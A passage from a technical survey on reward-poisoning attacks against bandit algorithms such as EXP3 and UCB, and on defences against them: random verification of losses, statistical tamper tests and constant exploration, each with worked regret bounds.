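With two arms, a million rounds and q = 0.01, the learner checks about 10,000 losses, and its regret bound is about 16,650, or 0.017 per round. Tuned EXP3 has the same bound per round in a game of 10,000 rounds with no false reports, because it also learns from about 10,000 true losses. If the target is always worse than the other arm by 0.5, the learner plays it in at most about 3.3% of rounds on average, even if the attacker falsifies every report.

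| Share of rounds checked | Expected checks | Bound on true regret | Most plays of a target worse by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,665 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 5,270 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 16,650 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 52,700 | 10.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 166,500 | 33% |

Targets that are almost as good as the best arm remain unprotected, as in any no-regret guarantee.

This protection increases the learner's regret when nobody attacks. In Ma and Zhou's easy game, with true losses of 0.5 and 0, the log-odds approximation gives a regret of about 8,300 at q = 0.01, compared with 830 for tuned EXP3 on honest reports. Under the simple attack, however, tuned EXP3 has a true regret close to 500,000.

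Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a learner that faces no attacker but may look at only m of its T losses. The best achievable regret is of order T√(K/m), and the learner can achieve this rate by tossing a coin with probability m/T to decide whether to look at each loss. With m = qT, the rate becomes √(KT/q), so checked EXP3 is within a factor of order √(ln K) of the best rate. Rangi and colleagues' lower bound has the same form and also covers learners that use unchecked reports, so those reports cannot improve the worst-case rate when the attacker has no limit.

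*On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) also divides each observed loss by both probabilities. Its algorithm first subtracts a prediction based on earlier losses, which keeps the estimates small when an arm's losses change little. The same step could make checked EXP3 less noisy if the predictions used only checked losses.

If each check counts as much as one unit of loss, the best q for two arms and a million rounds is about 0.009. The learner then makes about 8,900 checks and has a regret bound of about 17,700, for a total of 26,600. This total grows as T^(2/3), and Rangi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make the sum of regret and checks grow more slowly against an attacker without a limit.

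### What a check has to establish

The derivation assumes that checks are practical and that the attacker cannot corrupt them. The shopping site could use the payment provider's records to confirm a purchase if the attacker has access only to the site's own logs. Clicks and visits without a reaction are harder to confirm, because the site may have no second record of them.

A check also has to recover the loss from before the tampering, so verification works much less well against attackers who change the outcome itself than against those who falsify records. If an attacker floods a network route, the delay is real, and a second clock would only confirm it. Similarly, a purchase made with a coupon is a genuine purchase. To detect fake visitors, the site would have to find out whether a real customer was behind each visit.

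Some checks will fail, for example because a customer doesn't answer a follow-up question. *Learning on the Edge* (Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues, 2022) allows for this in a model where each loss becomes visible with a fixed but unknown probability, which the algorithm first estimates. If the learner can see an arm's loss only by playing it, and then only with probability ε, regret is of order √(KT/ε), up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds only if the chance of an answer doesn't depend on the loss. If satisfied customers reply more often, the checked losses will be too low on average.

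### Using checks as an alarm

A site could also run ordinary tuned EXP3 on all its reports and use random checks only to look for false reports. It must then choose which rounds to check after the reports arrive, since an attacker who knew the rounds in advance would report those losses honestly. The site doesn't need this secrecy if EXP3 updates only on checked losses.

If the site checks 1% of rounds, each false report has a 1% chance of being caught. The attacker's chance of remaining undetected falls to about 50% after 69 false reports and to 1% after about 460. Hijacking tuned EXP3 in the easy game takes at least about 600 false reports on average, and the chance of making that many undetected is about 0.2%. Exact checks also produce no false alarms.

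The site could learn at full speed until it found a false report, then reset its weights and continue with checked losses only. An attacker who only wanted to slow the learner down could still trigger this change on purpose, which would raise the regret bound for the remaining rounds about tenfold. Neither use of checks appears to have been tested on EXP3. Ma and Zhou's experiments cover only ordinary EXP3 and ExpRb.

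### Statistical tests and stealthy attacks

If the learner can't check the reported losses, it can only look for suspicious patterns in them. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test for the case where each arm's reward distribution is fixed. After each play, the learner calculates the arm's average reward so far and a range that should contain the true average. The range narrows as data accumulate. Because the true average doesn't change, all of an arm's ranges should contain it, so the learner raises an alarm if those ranges have no point in common. The learner can set the chance of a false alarm, which was 5% in the paper's experiments.

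Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB usually set off this alarm in games with 10 and 30 arms, because it forces a rival's average down as the game goes on. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that avoids the alarm. For most rivals, it makes the first reward very low and subtracts the same amount from every later one, so the rewards still vary naturally, but around a lower average. When the learner plays its first arm, the attacker has no other reward to compare with that arm's first one, so it leaves that reward alone and pulls the arm's average down at the second play, as far as the test allows. As the test's ranges narrow with further plays, the attacker lets the average rise slightly to stay within them.

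This attack succeeds against UCB and ε-greedy with high probability if the first reward is not too far above the target's true average. If it is too far above, an attack that doesn't trigger the alarm will very probably fail. However, Wang and colleagues construct low-regret learners that lack this protection, and a stealthy attack on them almost always succeeds.

Their model allows rewards of any size, but when rewards have a known minimum, the simple template passes the test. This is because it reports a loss of 1 for the rival from the first round on, so the rival's average never changes and all its ranges overlap. Only someone who knows what losses to expect would find the reports suspicious. If about 5% of visitors normally buy the rival product, the site's operator has good reason to investigate after showing it 1,665 times without a sale.

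An attacker can hide this pattern with a small increase in attack cost. Suppose that when the site shows the rival, the attacker reports a purchase in a random 10% of rounds and a loss of 1 in the rest. In the easy game, the rival's average reported loss falls from 1 to 0.9, and its gap to the target falls from 0.5 to 0.4. By the log-odds approximation, tuned EXP3 then plays the rival about 2,080 times, and the attack cost rises from 1,665 to about 1,870. The attacker can draw these random reports in advance, so the template is still a complete table of losses and the regret argument still applies.

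The test is also a poor fit for EXP3's usual purpose, because an arm's average can change without any tampering. A rival shop might cut its prices, or a holiday season might end, and the test would flag the change as an attack. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on UCB and ε-greedy, not EXP3.

Checking rewards would not expose some attacks, because they leave the rewards unchanged. In *Learning to Attack* (2026), the learner bases its choices on descriptions of the arms, and the attacker alters those descriptions. The attacker uses its own bandit algorithm to balance three aims: making the target look best, keeping the altered data close to normal data and avoiding sudden changes.

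### Smoothed responses

Zuo's defence, described earlier, keeps giving every arm a small fixed probability. It uses unchecked reports and accepts a weaker guarantee than low regret. Zuo measures performance by the competitive ratio, the learner's total true reward divided by that of the best arm, and aims for a long-run ratio of at least 1 − ε for some chosen ε above 0. Zuo also shows that no learner can guarantee a ratio that approaches 1 against every attack whose total is a vanishing share of T.

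If the best arm earns 0.5 per round and ε is 0.05, the learner must earn about 475,000 over a million rounds. It would meet this requirement by always playing a target arm that earns 0.48 per round, although its regret would be 20,000.

The basic version, the smoothed response, plays each arm other than the one with the best average so far with probability ε/K. A variant, the quantal response, gives more trials to arms whose averages are closer to the best.

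Zuo tested both on two arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.2 over 100,000 rounds. The attacker changed every reward of 1 from the better arm to 0 until it had used up its budget of 1,000. Learners that explored more found the better arm sooner but earned less in the long run.

By a rough calculation, the learner's recovery time depends heavily on its exploration rate. The attacker's budget lasts for about 2,000 plays of the better arm. That arm then needs another 1,333 plays without tampering before its average passes 0.2. If the learner plays that arm with probability 5%, these roughly 3,333 plays take about 67,000 rounds. At 10% they take about 33,000, and at 1% the game ends long before the learner recovers.

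Zuo's learners rely on averages of all past rewards, so they also assume fixed distributions, and Zuo did not test EXP3. But constant exploration can be added to EXP3 too. Suppose the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with probability γ in every round, as in the original version, and keeps γ fixed. No arm's probability then falls below γ/K, so one unit of tampering can shift an arm's estimated total by at most K/γ. Following this through the regret proof gives a bound on true regret of about

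γT + √(2KT ln K) + C(1 + K/γ),

where C is the attack cost. If C is a vanishing share of T, the average regret per round falls to γ or less in the long run. This is also a derivation, and it holds for arbitrary losses fixed in advance.

With two arms, a million rounds and γ = 0.05, constant exploration limits true regret to about 93,000 when the attack cost is 1,000. ExpRb's limit is about 21,000 if its designer correctly assumes that attack cost, but constant exploration doesn't require the designer to know it. Causing a true regret of 450,000 under constant exploration would require an attack cost of at least about 9,700, nearly six times the estimated attack cost of hijacking tuned EXP3 in the easy game.
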